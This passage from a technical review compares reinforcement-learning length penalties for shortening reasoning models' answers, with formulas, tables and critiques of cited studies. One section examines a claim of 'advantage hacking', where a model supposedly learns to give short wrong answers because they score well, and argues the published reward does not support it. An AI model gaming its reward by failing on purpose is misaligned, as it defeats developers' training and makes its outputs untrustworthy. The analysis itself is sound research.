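The main experiments used β = 10<sup>−7</sup>. If *L* is a plain token count, a 10,000-token answer to a problem the model always solves loses only 0.001. This small penalty can still have a large effect because GRPO, the training algorithm, usually divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of rollouts. When every rollout is correct, the division magnifies differences in length until they matter as much as correctness does in other groups. When some rollouts are right and others wrong, the difference in correctness determines the standard deviation, and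 the length penalty has almost no effect. With the usual division, then, ALP mainly shortens answers when all the rollouts are correct, rather than gradually increasing the pressure as problems get easier. The penalty would also have a strong effect when all the rollouts are wrong, and would favour the shortest wrong answer.

On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, ALP cut the average response on MATH500 from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME 2024 and 2025 combined, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But the tests capped responses at 4,096 tokens. The original model's AIME average was close to that limit, so many of its responses must have been cut off, and a model that writes less gains accuracy there just by finishing more of its answers.

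ALP reduced token use less on hard problems than on easy ones, but it did not give hard problems more tokens. After training, the model spent 5.35 times as many tokens on its hardest problems as on its easiest, up from 2.41 times, yet it used fewer tokens on AIME than before. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless describe ALP as moving saved tokens from easy problems to hard ones. *CODA* (2026) criticizes ASRR, another penalty that grows with the pass rate, for likewise failing to give hard problems more tokens.

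### Relaxing the penalty near the token limit

Apriel-Reasoner is a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, started from a common penalty that applies only near the token limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, responses of up to 14,000 tokens receive no penalty, and the penalty then rises linearly to 1 at the limit. Their difficulty-aware version multiplies the penalty on a correct rollout by the problem's pass rate. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses 0.5 if all eight rollouts are correct, but only 0.125 if two are. A wrong answer of the same length loses 0.5 whatever the pass rate.

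A separate rule applies the full length penalty to any response that hits the limit before finishing. Without it, a developer who reduced the penalty on wrong answers would also reduce it on responses that ramble until the software cuts them off. In the final run, wrong answers already received the full penalty, so the rule could matter only when a checker gave credit to an unfinished response.

The team trained the same base model on the same data with both the difficulty-aware penalty and the ordinary one, so the comparison between them is unusually clean. On AIME 2025, the ordinary penalty gave 71.7% accuracy with an average of 11,100 tokens, and the difficulty-aware penalty gave 78.3% with 11,300. The base model scored 73.3% with 16,600. The team did no training run without a penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortening either penalty caused.

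Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the ordinary penalty solved them. On the six hardest, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and responses got longer, as intended. But those six contribute only about 2.4 points to the overall gain, while five problems of medium difficulty contribute about 5.4 and the 19 easiest reduce it by 1.3. On four of the five medium problems, correct answers became shorter on average, so extra room to reason explains only part of the improvement. Sorting by one model's results also makes the other model look better than it is on the problems where the first did badly.

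### Remembering the shortest correct answer

Formulas that compare rollouts only with one another have no memory of shorter solutions from earlier in training. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, instead store the length *h* of the shortest correct answer found so far for each training problem, and score new rollouts against it:

$$f = \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{L(y)}{h},\ \pi\right)\right)$$

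The function *f* is close to 1 for a very short response, 0 for one as long as the record, and −1 for one at least twice that long. A correct response receives 1 + *f*, but never less than 0.3. A wrong response receives *f* if it is longer than the record and 0 otherwise, so every correct response scores higher than every wrong one.

Suppose the first correct answer to a problem takes 500 tokens. With no earlier record, it gets a reward of 1. If the model later solves the problem in 167 tokens, that answer gets 1.87 and sets a new record. The original 500-token answer would now get only 0.3.

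The record can fall but never rise, which is a weakness when a lucky guess sets it. If a model correctly guesses the answer to a competition problem after 50 tokens, the record for that problem stays at 50 or lower until training ends, even though it may be impossible to work out the answer in so few tokens.

HAPO cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response across GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 by 49%, from 7,710 tokens to 3,937, while accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2%. A control run that rewarded only correctness also shortened responses, to 5,674 tokens, and raised accuracy to 66.0%. Compared with that control, HAPO's responses were 31% shorter and its accuracy was 3.8 points lower.

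### Waiting for accuracy to hold steady

The Short-RL experiments mentioned earlier come from Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, who call their method a lazy length penalty. It adds three conditions to Kimi's formula. First, the penalty applies only to correct rollouts. Second, rollouts within a set length margin (200 tokens in the logic experiments) of the shortest correct one all get the same top score. Third, the penalty applies only while accuracy on the current batch is close to its best so far, within 5 percentage points in those experiments.

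The accuracy condition removes the length penalty whenever accuracy dips, which happened often early in training. The penalty can still apply from the first training step, even if the model is weak, because accuracy at that step is by definition the best so far. When the researchers loosened the condition until the penalty always applied, responses became shorter and accuracy fell. Reducing the 200-token margin to zero had the same effect.

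On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the lazy penalty solved 93% of test puzzles, compared with 79% without it, and its final responses averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. In a mathematics experiment with the DeepScaleR training recipe, the penalty cut final responses from 3,072 tokens to 1,700, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0%, compared with 47.2% without it. Adding Kimi's penalty in a second stage, after ordinary training, gave nearly the same length, 1,680 tokens, and 46.8% accuracy. But a second-stage penalty doesn't shorten the rollouts in the first stage, so the lazy penalty has a clearer advantage during training, where it made rollouts 33% shorter on average over the whole run.

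### The mastery gate

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, apply a stricter condition to each problem. Their method, developed at the Chinese company Xiaomi, charges for length only when every rollout in the group is correct. The penalty then depends on the median length *L*<sub>med</sub> and the longest length *L*<sub>max</sub> in the group:

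$$r_{\text{len}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L(y) \le L_{\text{med}} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{L(y)-L_{\text{med}}}{L_{\text{max}}-L_{\text{med}}} & \text{if } L_{\text{med}} < L(y) \le L_{\text{max}} \end{cases}$$

The total reward is 1 for a correct answer plus this term. If any rollout is wrong, correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, whatever their length. If the median equals the maximum, no rollout is penalized.

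In this example, eight correct rollouts have lengths of 2,000, 2,400, 2,800, 3,000, 3,400, 4,000, 5,200 and 7,200 tokens. The median is 3,200 tokens, and the penalty goes from 0 at that length to −1 at 7,200. The average reward is 0.78, and the last column shows each reward minus that average.

| Length | Penalty | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 3,000 (four rollouts) | 0 | 1 | +0.22 |
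| 3,400 | −0.05 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| 4,000 | −0.20 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| 5,200 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| 7,200 | −1 | 0 | −0.78 |

Training discourages the longest response most and treats the four shortest alike, so it gives no extra reward for a 2,000-token solution over a 3,000-token one. The 4,000-token response receives a penalty but still becomes slightly more likely. As with Kimi's formula, only a response's length relative to others in its group matters.

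Eight rollouts are a small sample, so the gate is sometimes wrong. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight right, and so passes the gate, only about two-thirds of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup> = 0.66). A model that solves it 70% of the time still passes about 6% of the time, and is then penalized for length on a problem it has not mastered.

The main experiment used MiMo-7B-RL, Xiaomi's own reasoning model. A tenth of each batch came from mastered problems, and the rest trained for correctness alone. After 170 steps, average length on AIME had fallen by 18.8% and accuracy by 0.3 points. After 385 steps, length had fallen by 37.5% and accuracy by 2.7 points. Two alternatives penalized responses to all problems beyond a fixed length, either 18,000 or 26,000 tokens. Both shortened responses more slowly and gave a worse trade-off between length and accuracy. Neither comparison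 isolates the effect of limiting the penalty to mastered problems, because both alternatives also replaced the group's median with a fixed threshold.

Accuracy collapses if training with the gate goes on too long (see the next section), so Li, Duo and colleagues stop early and then train for correctness alone. This last stage recovers accuracy but undoes much of the reduction in length. In one run, 20 steps with the penalty made responses 16% shorter, and another 90 steps without it raised accuracy by about a point but returned length to 97% of the original.

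### Charging the least useful steps

All of these methods give a response one score for its length, so a page of repetition lowers the reward as much as a page of derivation. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SWAP, a method that divides the penalty among the steps of a response.

1. The software cuts the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
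2. After each step, it measures the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. The step's gain is the rise in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens.
3. If the response is longer than the median correct one, it incurs a total penalty proportional to the excess.
4. Each step *k* with gain *g<sub>k</sub>* pays a share of that penalty proportional to exp(−*g<sub>k</sub>*/τ), so steps with small gains pay most. The constant τ controls how unequal the shares are.

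Suppose the median correct response takes 1,000 tokens and one correct rollout takes 1,400 tokens over four steps. At full strength, the total penalty is 0.4. With τ = 1, it is split among the steps as follows.

| Step | Gain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up an equation | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Solves it | 1.5 | 0.029 |
| Restates the answer | 0 | 0.128 |
| Checks the answer | 0 | 0.128 |

The second step multiplies the answer's probability by about 4.5 and receives the smallest penalty. Setting up the equation receives almost as large a penalty as restating the answer, even though the solution depends on it. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) therefore argues that a step's value depends on whether later steps use it. Its method, RECAP, maps which steps support which others and passes credit back from the final answer along those links.

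SWAP partly remedies this. It also rewards each step for raising the answer's probability to a new high, and it credits every token with the rewards of its own step and all later ones. The tokens that set up the equation therefore share in the reward for solving it, but so would the tokens of a pointless detour just before the solution.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SWAP reduced the average response across five mathematics benchmarks from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. A variant that spread the same total penalty evenly over the steps reached the same accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so targeting the penalty at particular steps cut the length by a further 25%. Training with the reward for progress but no length penalty reached 52.5% with 5,726 tokens, so most of the remaining gains did not come from the length penalty.

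### Charging only for what follows the answer

The method that *Correct, Concise and Complete* proposes leaves the route to the answer alone. It finds where the correct answer first appears in a correct response and deducts the share of tokens that come afterwards:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}} - \frac{L(y) - L_{\text{first}}}{L(y)}$$

The response from the SAGE study that reached its answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452 would lose 452/952, or 0.47. A 10,000-token derivation that stops at the answer would lose nothing. The penalty doesn't require an estimate of difficulty, because the model can use as many tokens as it needs to reach its first correct answer.

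The reward doesn't penalise a check that corrects a wrong answer, but it does penalise one that finds no mistake. Whether a check will find a mistake isn't known in advance. Suppose a check is as long as the derivation and always corrects a wrong answer. It lowers the reward by 0.5 if the first answer was right and raises it by 1 if it was wrong, so checking raises the expected reward only when the first answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

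Such checks may rarely change the answer. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *APR* that the first complete answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its final answer in 95.8% of MATH500 responses. The model also kept writing after wrong answers. The text after the answer first settled made up 42.5% of the chain of thought in incorrect responses and 39.8% in correct ones. Their method therefore penalizes that text whether the answer is right or wrong.

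Both methods have to locate the answer first, which is difficult in free-form text because the same number may appear as an intermediate result. Chang and colleagues trained a separate model to find the sentence containing the answer. It chose the exact sentence in 66.4% of test cases, and most of its errors were near misses. A model in training could also learn to do its checking before it writes the answer, where neither penalty applies.

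*Know When to Stop* (2026) gives full credit to a passage that first reaches the correct answer and less credit to each repeated confirmation. It penalizes passages that drift away from the correct answer, and the penalty grows with every token.

The Amazon team first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own shortest correct solutions, then trained it with the penalty. On MATH500, responses fell from 4,837 tokens to 3,098 and accuracy stayed about the same. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, they fell from 17,402 to 13,017, and accuracy dropped 4.6 points, from 68.5% to 63.9%. The average loss across all seven benchmarks was only 0.9 points. A penalty can therefore hurt accuracy on hard problems even when it never applies to the derivation, perhaps because those are the problems where rechecking finds errors.

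### Why the reported savings can't be ranked

The table gives the changes in length and accuracy relative to each starting model. It omits the lazy penalty, whose results are relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Starting model | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | DeepScaleR-1.5B | −72%; −1 point | −42%; +2 points (2024 and 2025) |
| Apriel | Apriel-Base, 15B | not reported | −32%; +5.0 (2025) |
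| HAPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −54%; +1.9 | −44%; −2.8 (2024) |
| Mastery gate | MiMo-7B-RL | −42%; −0.8 | −32%; −1.7 (2025) |
| SWAP | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −67%; +3.1 | −62%; −0.2 (2025) |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | Qwen3-8B | −36%; +0.4 | −25%; −4.6 (2025) |

The reported results don't establish that SWAP beats HAPO, because the two papers' measurements of the same untrained model disagree, even though both tests allowed 32,768 tokens and used the same sampling settings. Huang, Zhang and Cardie recorded 6,449 tokens and 79.2% accuracy on MATH500, while Li, Li and colleagues recorded 4,777 tokens and 83.4%. The first length is 35% greater, a larger gap than many of the differences between methods.

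A lower token limit distorts results further. DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 81% on MATH500 in the ALP tests, which capped answers at 4,096 tokens, and 88% in the HAPO tests. Some starting models also give longer answers than others, which leaves more to cut. HAPO shortened DeepScaleR's answers by 33% on average, and those of the more verbose model it was built from by 49%. The savings in the table also include any shortening that ordinary training would have produced.

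Comparisons within one paper avoid some of these problems, though researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Xiang and colleagues compared ALP with published models trained on different data and for different numbers of steps. Pardinas and colleagues say they ran no matched comparison with other difficulty-aware methods. The most informative experiments change one part of a single training recipe, as in the comparisons of Apriel's two penalties and of SWAP's even and uneven shares. These suggest that targeting a penalty at particular problems or steps helps, but they don't show which way of targeting it is best.

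### Whether pass rate measures difficulty

ALP, Apriel's penalty and the mastery gate all use the pass rate to decide which problems can tolerate a length penalty. The pass rate is how often one model gets a problem right at one point in training, so the same problem may have a pass rate of 20% for a small model and 100% for a larger one, or for the same small model a thousand steps later. This makes the pass rate useful for deciding when to start shortening, because the penalty applies only once the model can solve the problem.

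The pass rate is a less reliable guide to how much reasoning a problem needs. A long but routine calculation may have a pass rate of 100% and still take 5,000 tokens, yet ALP applies its largest per-token penalty to such a problem. The mastery gate handles this case better because it compares the calculation only with other correct solutions to the same problem.

A low pass rate is also ambiguous. The problem may need more reasoning, the model may be unable to solve it at any length, or the answer key may be wrong. Truncation can also lower the pass rate on an easy problem if the model's answers are needlessly long and exceed the token limit. A penalty tied to the pass rate then becomes weaker, even though those answers should be shortened. Apriel's rule for unfinished responses guards against this.

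Models also don't necessarily write the most on the problems they find hardest. In *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026), responses were longest on moderately hard problems and shorter on both the hardest and the easiest ones. The paper interprets the shorter answers on the hardest problems as overconfidence. Its method encourages exploration on hard problems and penalizes length only on easy ones.

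After training, no pass rate is available, so the model must judge from the problem itself how much to write. Xiang and colleagues found that their trained model used about 500 tokens on the MATH500 problems it solved most reliably and nearly 3,000 on those it usually failed. They take this as evidence that it had learned to recognize difficulty. Some of the pattern may instead arise because responses that go off track tend to be both long and wrong.

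A penalty restricted to easy problems can also shorten answers to hard ones. *DARE* (2026) describes a method that updates its estimate of each problem's difficulty as the model changes. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, adding a length penalty only to easy problems shortened GSM8K responses by 37%, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.4%. But responses to olympiad problems also became 17% shorter, and accuracy on them fell from 24.0% to 22.0%.

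## How training for brevity breaks down

Before a length penalty changes a model, the training algorithm compares the rewards within a group of rollouts, rescales them and spreads the result over the tokens of each rollout. These steps can make a mild penalty severe, and some of them shorten answers even without a penalty. A penalty that avoids these problems still harms the model if training goes on too long, and it may also do harm if it is introduced before the model has learned to reason.

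### A coefficient that cancels out

The coefficient α in Arora and Zanette's reward is supposed to set how strongly training favours short answers. With GRPO, α loses this effect on problems where every rollout is correct, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Arora and Zanette show this for a group whose rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1.

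1. The average reward is 1 − α/2.
2. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by √12, which here is α/√12.
3. The shortest rollout has a reward of 1, which is α/2 above the average.

Its advantage after the division is

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \frac{\sqrt{12}}{2} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The longest rollout has a reward of 1 − α, so its advantage is −√3. The coefficient α cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so a coefficient of 0.01 penalizes length as strongly as one of 0.4. This happens in any group where every answer is correct, because each reward is 1 minus α times a length score. The even spread of length scores only determines the value √3.

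One wrong rollout changes this completely, as it does with the ALP penalty. The table gives the difference in advantage, after the division, between the shortest and longest correct rollouts in the earlier example, where the correct rollouts had 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

| Group | α = 0.01 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct rollouts | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| The same three and one wrong | 0.013 | 0.28 |

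At α = 0.01, the push towards brevity is almost 200 times as strong in the group without a failure. When Arora and Zanette switched the division on, response length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply with it. They think the change was too large for the model to adjust to.

A developer can recognise this failure by lowering α and checking whether answers to easy problems still shrink about as fast. The simplest remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation, as Arora and Zanette do. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which wrong answers to other problems keep large.

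### Answers that shrink without a penalty

GRPO usually divides by response length, which lets wrong answers grow longer but also shortens correct ones. Even with no length penalty (α = 0), training reinforces each token of a 300-token correct answer ten times as strongly as each token of a 3,000-token one with the same advantage. Whether responses get longer or shorter overall depends on how often the model is right and how much its response lengths vary. In Arora and Zanette's runs at α = 0, responses on MATH500 got shorter, and removing the division eliminated this shortening.

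The lengthening effect can dominate in a weaker model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained in long reasoning. At the start of training, its response lengths for a single problem had a standard deviation of 110% of their mean, against 45% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Dividing by each rollout's length made the rollouts' weights very unequal. Wrong answers stayed much longer than correct ones, and the model scored worse than with a version that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives tokens with the same advantage the same weight in long and short rollouts.

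Shrinking answers can also be a sign of a numerical fault. In preliminary runs without a length penalty, Nohara and colleagues collected rollouts for 512 problems and made 16 updates from them. Responses got shorter while scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 fell. When they made a single update from each batch of 64 problems, responses got longer and the scores held steady.

The instability showed up as a growing gap between the probabilities that the rollout software and the training software computed for the same tokens, which should be nearly equal. With the distilled model, both runs in the common BF16 number format diverged. Switching to FP16, which stores numbers more precisely, narrowed the gap and stabilised training.

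### Length terms on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reports experiments on why training with length penalties so often collapses. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using 16 rollouts per problem and changing only the reward. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a second coefficient, β, scaled a length term on wrong answers. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on MATH500, where the untrained model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

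| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%; 4,678 | 87.8%; 2,778 | 87.8%; 2,879 | 86.8%; 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%; 2,977 | 67.8%; 970 | 65.4%; 1,005 | 82.8%; 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%; 2,255 | 59.6%; 591 | 65.8%; 901 | 66.2%; 1,453 |

The paper concludes that any continuous length term on wrong answers makes collapse very likely. It attributes this partly to groups in which every rollout is wrong, where β cancels just as α does in all-correct groups. That would explain why a β of 0.01 can do as much harm as a β of 0.1.

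The problem with such groups is that a difference of a few tokens gets the same weight as a difference of thousands. The paper also says, incorrectly, that the advantages in these groups grow without limit as the lengths become similar. In a group of two they are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

There is also reason to doubt that the term on wrong answers caused most of the damage. According to the printed formula, a wrong answer loses β(1 − *L*/*L*<sub>limit</sub>), so longer wrong answers lose less. If the code matches the formula, β pushed wrong answers to get longer, the opposite of the paper's explanation. One run with β = 0 also ended lower than the runs with β above zero. Another run, which used a published reward called GRPO-LEAD that gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, fell to 55.8%.

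All these collapsed runs rewarded brevity in correct answers and divided by the standard deviation. On a problem that the model solves 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 are entirely correct, and length alone determines the advantages in those groups. Even on a problem that the model gets wrong 80% of the time, only 2.8% of groups are entirely wrong. Excessive shortening of correct answers therefore probably explains more of the collapse than the paper suggests.

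Penalizing long wrong answers is still risky. In one run that applied a plain linear length penalty to both right and wrong answers, the score fell to 68.0%, with answers averaging 561 tokens.

The paper reports a warning sign of collapse, the share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. This share stayed below 35% in the stable runs, but in the runs that collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

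Its remedy, ACOER, applies the length term only to correct answers. It compares their length with a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers and never falls below 512 tokens. It also raises the strength of the brevity bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and lowers it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 points over 100 steps.

ACOER reached 88.4% on MATH500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the untrained model and 48% fewer than a model trained for correctness alone. On the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from one training run, which is weak evidence of stability because the simpler correct-only reward was stable in one run and collapsed in the next. ACOER also still divides by the standard deviation, so lowering the bonus strength changes almost nothing in a group where every answer is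 correct, for the same reason that α cancels.

### When wrong answers lower the baseline

Giving wrong answers a flat zero has a cost of its own, which Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call dilution of the length baseline. Suppose a correct answer of *L* tokens earns 1 − γ*L* and a wrong one earns 0. If *p* is the pass rate and *L̄* the average length of the correct rollouts, the advantage of a correct rollout before any division is

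$$A = (1-p) - \gamma\,(L - p\,\bar{L})$$

The formula compares *L* with *p* times *L̄*, though a fair comparison would use *L̄* itself. Take a hard problem with a pass rate of one quarter, correct answers averaging 8,000 tokens and a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens. A correct answer of average length has an advantage of 0.45 instead of 0.75, as if it were 6,000 tokens too long. The correct rollouts still rank in the same order, but training reinforces all of them less on the problems where correct answers are scarcest.

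A drop in accuracy mainly on hard problems is a sign that training for brevity is breaking down. Peng and colleagues compute separate advantages for correctness and length, compare lengths only among correct rollouts, and multiply the length advantage by the pass rate. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, their method gave an average accuracy of 68.5% on four mathematics benchmarks with 4,908 tokens. Training without a penalty gave 68.1% with 6,061 tokens, and GRPO with a linear penalty gave 64.6% with 4,747.

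However, dilution doesn't explain most of that loss. The linear penalty did the most harm on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where it lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 76.1%. On AIME 2025 the gap was only 1.7 points. Easy problems have pass rates near 1, so they cause hardly any dilution. But they produce many all-correct groups, and the linear-penalty run divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, while the new method doesn't.

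### Shortening past the useful point

A penalty that avoids these faults can still ruin a model if training continues long enough. Li and colleagues at Xiaomi, who devised the mastery gate, measured the trade-off at four points in one training run.

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

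Doubling the saving from 18.8% to 37.5% cost nine times as much accuracy.

In another experiment, they trained MiMo-7B-SFT, the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, with mastered problems making up 10%, 20%, 40% or 90% of each batch. Only those problems could teach it to shorten its answers. Accuracy on AIME held steady or rose slightly at first, but it eventually collapsed with every mixture, and sooner when mastered problems made up more of the batch. The collapsed model gave a wrong final answer with no reasoning before it, rather than repeating itself or writing nonsense.

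Average length alone doesn't reveal the collapse, because it falls smoothly both before and during it. Li and colleagues also track accuracy on held-out problems, and stop training when accuracy starts a sustained decline while length is still falling. Accuracy may also suffer if answers shorten too quickly. Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model lost much more accuracy at α = 0.4 than at lower settings, and they suspect its answers shrank too fast for the model to adapt.

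### Whether the model learns to fail on purpose

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to "advantage hacking". In their account, the model learns to give short wrong answers on some problems because these score higher than correct answers do after the length penalty. The model then starts doing the same on other problems.

The published reward doesn't support this claim. The length penalty applies only when every rollout in a group is correct, and a wrong rollout always earns 0, whatever its length. A correct rollout earns at least 0, with the minimum going to the longest rollout in an all-correct group. A wrong answer can therefore at most tie with a correct answer from another group.

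A failure does help the other rollouts. In the earlier example of eight correct rollouts, the rewards added up to 6.25. If the 7,200-token rollout had been wrong, the other seven would have earned 1 each, for a total of 7. But the algorithm credits each rollout only for its own reward. The failed one would have an advantage of 0 − 7/8, or −0.875, so training would make it less likely. The hack could work if the code also penalized length in all-wrong groups, which the formula rules out.

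A likelier cause is that the method sets no minimum answer length, since the penalty compares each rollout only with others in its group. The gate should turn off the penalty as accuracy falls, but the software fills a fixed share of each batch with problems that the model still solves every time, so the penalty keeps favoring shorter answers while the model gets worse. If answering immediately works on the easiest of these problems, the habit can spread to problems where it fails.

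Li and colleagues are at least right that once every rollout for a problem is an immediate wrong answer, all the advantages are zero, and training on that problem can't bring the reasoning back.

### Two opposite results with truncation

The bluntest length penalty is truncation, which cuts a response off at a limit and scores the unfinished answer zero. Li and colleagues tried it in place of their gradual penalty on problems the model had already mastered. The training updates grew explosively, and the model soon lost accuracy. Its responses got longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition. They concluded that a length penalty has to be gradual.

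Liu and colleagues report the opposite in *DLER*. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, cutting off every response at 4,000 tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the average response fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy did not fall on any of them. On AIME 2024, the model scored 55.4% with 13,241 tokens before training and 55.6% with 3,230 after.

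Plain GRPO also failed in this paper, because accuracy on AIME fell along with answer length. The paper identifies three causes and changes the training to address each one.

- **Noisy advantages.** A cut-off response scores zero even if its reasoning was on course, so rewards vary more as the limit tightens. Liu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch rather than of each group. Accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 points above plain GRPO at a similar length.
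- **Too little variety.** The model began to concentrate its probability on a few continuations. The cap on updates had blocked about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that open a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper cap let the model keep learning from them.
- **Uninformative groups.** At the start, nearly half of the problems had 16 rollouts that all scored zero, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, about 40% had 16 that all scored one. The software discards both kinds and samples other problems until the batch is full.

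Without the last change, average response length settled near 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, responses quickly got shorter, then grew again to use more of the limit.

The raised upper cap can't by itself explain why the two studies' results differ, because Li and colleagues' algorithm had one too. Unlike DLER, their algorithm kept uninformative groups and divided by each group's standard deviation. Their cut-off also depended on the model's recent answers to each problem, while DLER's stayed at 4,000 tokens. A response that fits within a fixed limit gains nothing from being shorter, but when the limit follows the model's answers, each round of shortening can lower the next limit. If the cut-off was the median length, it would also turn about half of an all-correct group into failures. Neither study tests these differences separately, but together they show that truncation does not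 always fail.

Liu and colleagues also tried several other penalties, including L1-Max, in the same recipe. Some shortened answers more and others kept more accuracy, but none was better on both. This supports their view that the training algorithm matters more than the penalty formula. But they don't report results for the same training without a length limit, and some of the accuracy probably comes from the extra reinforcement learning.

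The recipe worked less well on a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, responses became about 55% shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to public training problems that are too easy for this model. They recovered the accuracy by taking the original weights and adding only the largest quarter of the weight changes from training, scaled down to 70%. The merged model scored 66.7%, and its responses were still 46% shorter.

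### The length at which accuracy peaks

A developer also needs to know how short answers can get before accuracy falls, and whether the model is ready for a penalty. In a 2026 ICML study, Nohara and colleagues trained copies of the same models with different length penalties at different strengths, then plotted accuracy against average response length. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning from a larger model, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length on both mathematics and coding. Training without a penalty produced answers longer than this, and training with a strong penalty produced shorter ones.

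Strong penalties still did worse when every run had the same computing time, so training on fewer tokens does not fully explain why short answers did worse. The pattern also remained when the token limit in the tests was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000, so long answers did not do worse because of being cut off.

To see what was going wrong, the researchers sampled up to 64 responses per problem and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The most common answer can be right even when most responses are wrong, for example if 40% give the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right more often, even where average accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Long reasoning therefore moved the model towards the right answer overall but made single attempts less consistent. With very short responses, the most common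 answer was often wrong. The best length probably depends on how people use the model, since someone who takes a majority vote over many responses can benefit from longer ones than someone who samples once.

The evidence is less clear for models that are still learning to reason. A length penalty can hold them back, but it doesn't always. In an early version of the study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved steadily as its responses got longer, and every increase in the penalty lowered its accuracy. Nohara and colleagues suggest that such a model needs long, exploratory responses to acquire reasoning. The later experiments used a larger base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose with length from 13.3% to 21.5%, but on AIME 2024 a run with a penalty beat the run without one.

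### Compressing between two rounds of ordinary training

Li and colleagues designed a three-stage schedule with this concern in mind. It trains the model for correctness alone, then for compression, then for correctness alone again. They put Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, through the schedule twice.

After 150 steps of ordinary training, 15 steps with the penalty cut the average response length by 21% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Another 145 ordinary steps recovered the accuracy, but the reduction in length shrank to 10%. The second loop had 10 steps with the penalty and 280 without. It ended with the highest accuracy of the run, more than a point above the start, but responses were only 3% shorter than the originals.

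These net savings are far below the 20% to 40% that Li and colleagues report for their method. The larger savings come from models that have just finished the compression stage, before the last round of ordinary training makes their answers longer again. The net figures may understate the benefit, because ordinary training alone might have made responses longer. A training run of equal length without the compression steps would settle this and show whether compression contributed to the extra point of accuracy, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

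Part of the saving lasts. The shortest responses, which come from easy problems, stayed short through the later ordinary training. The longest responses remained near the token limit throughout.

The change of stage takes effect with a delay, which Li and colleagues attribute to the optimizer carrying momentum from earlier updates into later ones. In their run with MiMo-7B-RL, accuracy began to recover 15 steps after they removed the penalty, but length did not start to rise until step 25. Stopping the last stage soon after that might keep more of the saving than the 3% that remained at the end of the run.

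## Shortening answers without a length term in the reward

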